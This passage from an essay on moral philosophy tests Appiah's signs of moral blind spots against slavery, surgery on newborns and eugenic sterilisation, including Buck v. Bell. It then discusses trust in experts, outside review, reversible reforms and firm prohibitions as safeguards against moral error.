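Appiah's examples came from slavery. Patheos' *Today's moral blind spots* quotes him saying that defenders of slavery asked how anyone could grow cotton without slaves, and that people who ate slave-grown sugar did not think about where it came from, so abolitionists published drawings of slave ships. Appiah used the signs to identify four present-day practices, including the prison system and, as Goodwin notes in *Future Shame*, industrial meat production and the abuse of the environment.

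The signs fit the British slave trade of 1750 fairly well. Richard Baxter, Montesquieu and several Quakers had already published criticisms, though few people had read them. Defenders talked mostly about profit and national prosperity. Sugar buyers could avoid thinking about the ships, but Newton spent months at a time on one and could not. The signs would therefore have worked better for sugar buyers than for slave-ship captains like him.

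Appiah's signs fit surgery on newborns in 1980 less well. Doctors did appeal to nature, saying that newborns' nerves were immature, and to necessity, because they feared the drugs would kill. But the public had heard no argument against the practice, because hardly anyone outside medicine knew of it. Doctors had failed to test their assumption, but there is little evidence that they were avoiding the answer. A parent or surgeon who relied on the signs would probably have missed this error, which was mainly factual.

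### Eugenic sterilisation, a reform that became a wrong

A method for finding errors should also not condemn harmless practices or approve harmful reforms. Eugenic sterilisation is a hard test because many educated people regarded it as progress. Indiana passed the first such law in 1907, and about thirty American states eventually had one. These states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, some under pressure and others at their own request.

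The best-known victim was Carrie Buck, a young woman in a Virginia institution. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. At her trial a social worker testified that Buck's baby, not yet eight months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". The child later made the honour roll at school. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Buck.

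In 1927 sterilisation clearly showed only one of Appiah's signs, which was that critics had made their case in public. Catholics opposed it, the writer G. K. Chesterton had attacked eugenics in a book, and courts in several states had struck down earlier laws. But supporters offered plenty of moral arguments, such as that they were sparing children from miserable lives and protecting the public. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in his opinion for the court that a nation which could ask its best citizens to die for it could ask others for a lesser sacrifice. Supporters also weren't obviously avoiding the facts, since they had spent years collecting family histories that looked like research, though many were worthless.

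The signs look even worse when applied to the practice that eugenicists wanted to end, which was letting people they considered unfit have children. By 1910 eugenicists had been arguing against this for decades. They thought their opponents relied on religious tradition and sentiment. They also accused respectable people of ignoring what went on in asylums and poorhouses, and published lurid family histories to make them pay attention, much as abolitionists had published drawings of slave ships. A eugenicist could have gone through Appiah's list and concluded that later generations would agree with him.

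Suppose a person becomes suspicious of any practice that clearly shows at least two of the signs. The results are then as follows:

| Practice | Arguments already public | Appeals to tradition, nature or necessity | Avoidance of facts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1750 | Yes, but little read | Mostly | Yes, among customers | Hit |
| Surgery on newborns, 1980 | No | Yes | Unclear | Miss |
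| Eugenic sterilisation, 1927 | Yes | Seldom | Unclear | Miss |
| Leaving "unfit" people free to have children, 1910 | Yes | Yes, as eugenicists saw it | Yes, as eugenicists saw it | False alarm |

That makes one hit, two misses and one false alarm. The hit, slavery, is weaker evidence than it seems because Appiah used it to illustrate the signs. A more generous judge could count doctors' failure to test newborns' pain as avoidance, which would turn one miss into a hit. Four hand-picked cases can't establish how often the signs work, but they do show that prejudice can also affect how people apply them, because the person applying them has to decide whether the other side's reason is a moral argument or mere tradition. The signs are useful for choosing what to investigate, but they can't establish that a practice is wrong.

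### Whom a society believes

The philosopher Allen Buchanan has written about eugenics as a failure of trust. He grew up in the segregated American South and learned its racist beliefs from relatives, teachers and clergy, whom a child has good reason to trust. People can't check most of what they know, so they have to rely on others, and their society teaches them whom to rely on. Buchanan uses the term "social moral epistemology" for the study of how such arrangements help or hinder moral judgement.

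In *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics* (2007), Buchanan argues that bad values alone can't explain eugenics. Many eugenicists sincerely believed that hereditary defects were spreading fast enough to ruin their societies. If they had been right, ordinary moral principles might have seemed to justify drastic measures, as they do in an epidemic. The public believed the claim because scientists, doctors and officials made it, and trusted these experts more than their evidence warranted. Buchanan therefore recommends free expression, open competition for positions of authority, and a culture in which people will consider reasons from anyone.

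The United States had considerable free expression in 1927. This did not protect Carrie Buck, but it let critics of eugenics keep publishing. Nazi Germany silenced its critics and sterilised about 400,000 people in roughly a decade, far more than all the American states together did in seventy years. This comparison only suggests that open criticism limits the damage, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

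Critics need protection as well as permission to speak. The Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay for publishing without approval, and Peter Bryce kept quiet about Canada's schools until he had retired. Appointing someone to disagree is less effective than having real dissenters like the Chester Quakers, who kept raising the issue of slavery at the Yearly Meeting. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

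Outside review can fail if the reviewers share the assumptions of those they are reviewing. From 1932 the United States Public Health Service studied about 400 black men in Alabama with syphilis, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, an employee, objected in 1966 and 1968. The service convened a panel of almost all doctors, which recommended in 1969 that the study continue. The study ended only after Buxtun told a journalist about it in 1972. Virginia's sterilisation law likewise provided for a hearing and appeals, but Buck's lawyer was a friend of the men who wanted to sterilise her and had once served on the institution's board. He called no witnesses. Reviewers need to be independent enough to reach an unwelcome answer, and the people affected need an advocate who is really on their side. Elizabeth Anderson thinks the powerful need to face contention,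 and review with these safeguards is a modest, official form of it.

### When correction does the damage

People who are eager to correct a moral error can commit another. Many eugenicists thought they were correcting society's neglect of future generations, and the founders of Canada's residential schools thought they were rescuing children. In their zeal, they mistook objections for the prejudice they were fighting. Someone who has just learned about moral blind spots may be especially prone to this, because they can now explain disagreement as other people's blind spots.

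One safeguard is to prefer changes that people can undo. A government can close a bad school, even if it can't undo the harm to former pupils, but surgeons in the 1920s could rarely reverse a sterilisation. The sunset clauses that Evan Williams recommends would have stopped further operations but wouldn't have helped anyone already sterilised. The harder an intervention is to reverse, the more evidence its supporters should have before they begin.

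Small trials are another safeguard. Kanwaljeet Anand's first trial gave doctors reason to use fentanyl in surgery, and a later trial on ventilated babies suggested that the correction could be taken too far. But a trial is only useful if the results appear soon enough and someone impartial judges them. In 1929 two supporters of sterilisation published a study of about 6,000 operations in California and declared the policy a success. Its purpose was to improve later generations, and it was too early to know whether it had.

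Eugenicists would have learned more from a calculation. In 1917 the British geneticist Reginald Punnett worked out how slowly sterilisation would reduce feeble-mindedness, assuming, as many eugenicists did, that a single recessive gene caused it. A person shows a recessive trait only if they inherit the gene from both parents. If the gene makes up a fraction *q* of all copies, then *q*² of the population will have the trait. If nobody with the trait has children, the gene's fraction after *n* generations will be *q*/(1 + *nq*). Suppose one person in a hundred has the trait, so that *q* is 0.1. The share of people with the trait would fall by about 17 per cent in the first generation, but it would take 22 generations to reach one in a thousand and 90 to reach one in ten thousand. The decline is slow because most copies of the gene belong to healthy carriers, whom nobody was proposing to sterilise.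 The single-gene theory was false, but even if it had been true, sterilisation would have achieved far less than eugenicists promised.

These safeguards apply to imposing something new on people, and are much weaker reasons to delay ending a harm. The Quakers spent seventy years being cautious about slavery, and Condorcet wanted to free slaves gradually in case emancipation went badly. That caution harmed the slaves. Freeing people does not require a pilot study first, though they may need help afterwards.

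The strictest safeguard is a prohibition that people keep even when they hear a persuasive argument for breaking it. Persuasive arguments for doing terrible things to people have often been wrong. Suppose that only one in a hundred proposals to break a certain prohibition is justified, and that a careful person finds 90 per cent of the justified proposals convincing, along with 10 per cent of the unjustified ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, nine justified and 99 unjustified ones will convince her, so a proposal that convinces her has only about an 8 per cent chance of being justified. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks justified exceptions are common will get a different answer. But if such exceptions are rare, even a careful person may do better by keeping to the rule.

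Exceptions also tend to grow. In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes reasoned from an earlier ruling that allowed compulsory vaccination, and called its principle "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". Each step can look small to someone who has already accepted the one before. Himmler's officers and Kopelev had learned to treat their reluctance as weakness, and a firm rule against killing prisoners or taking a family's last food would have given that reluctance some support.

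A firm prohibition can itself be a moral error. Huckleberry Finn believed he must never help a slave escape, because that was stealing, and he would have done great harm by obeying this rule. The safest prohibitions are probably those against killing, maiming or confining people, with no exception for people of low rank. Even these need narrow exceptions, agreed in advance, because doctors have to operate on unconscious patients and courts have to imprison dangerous criminals. But a rule against operating on a healthy woman without her consent would have protected Carrie Buck even from judges who believed everything the experts told them.
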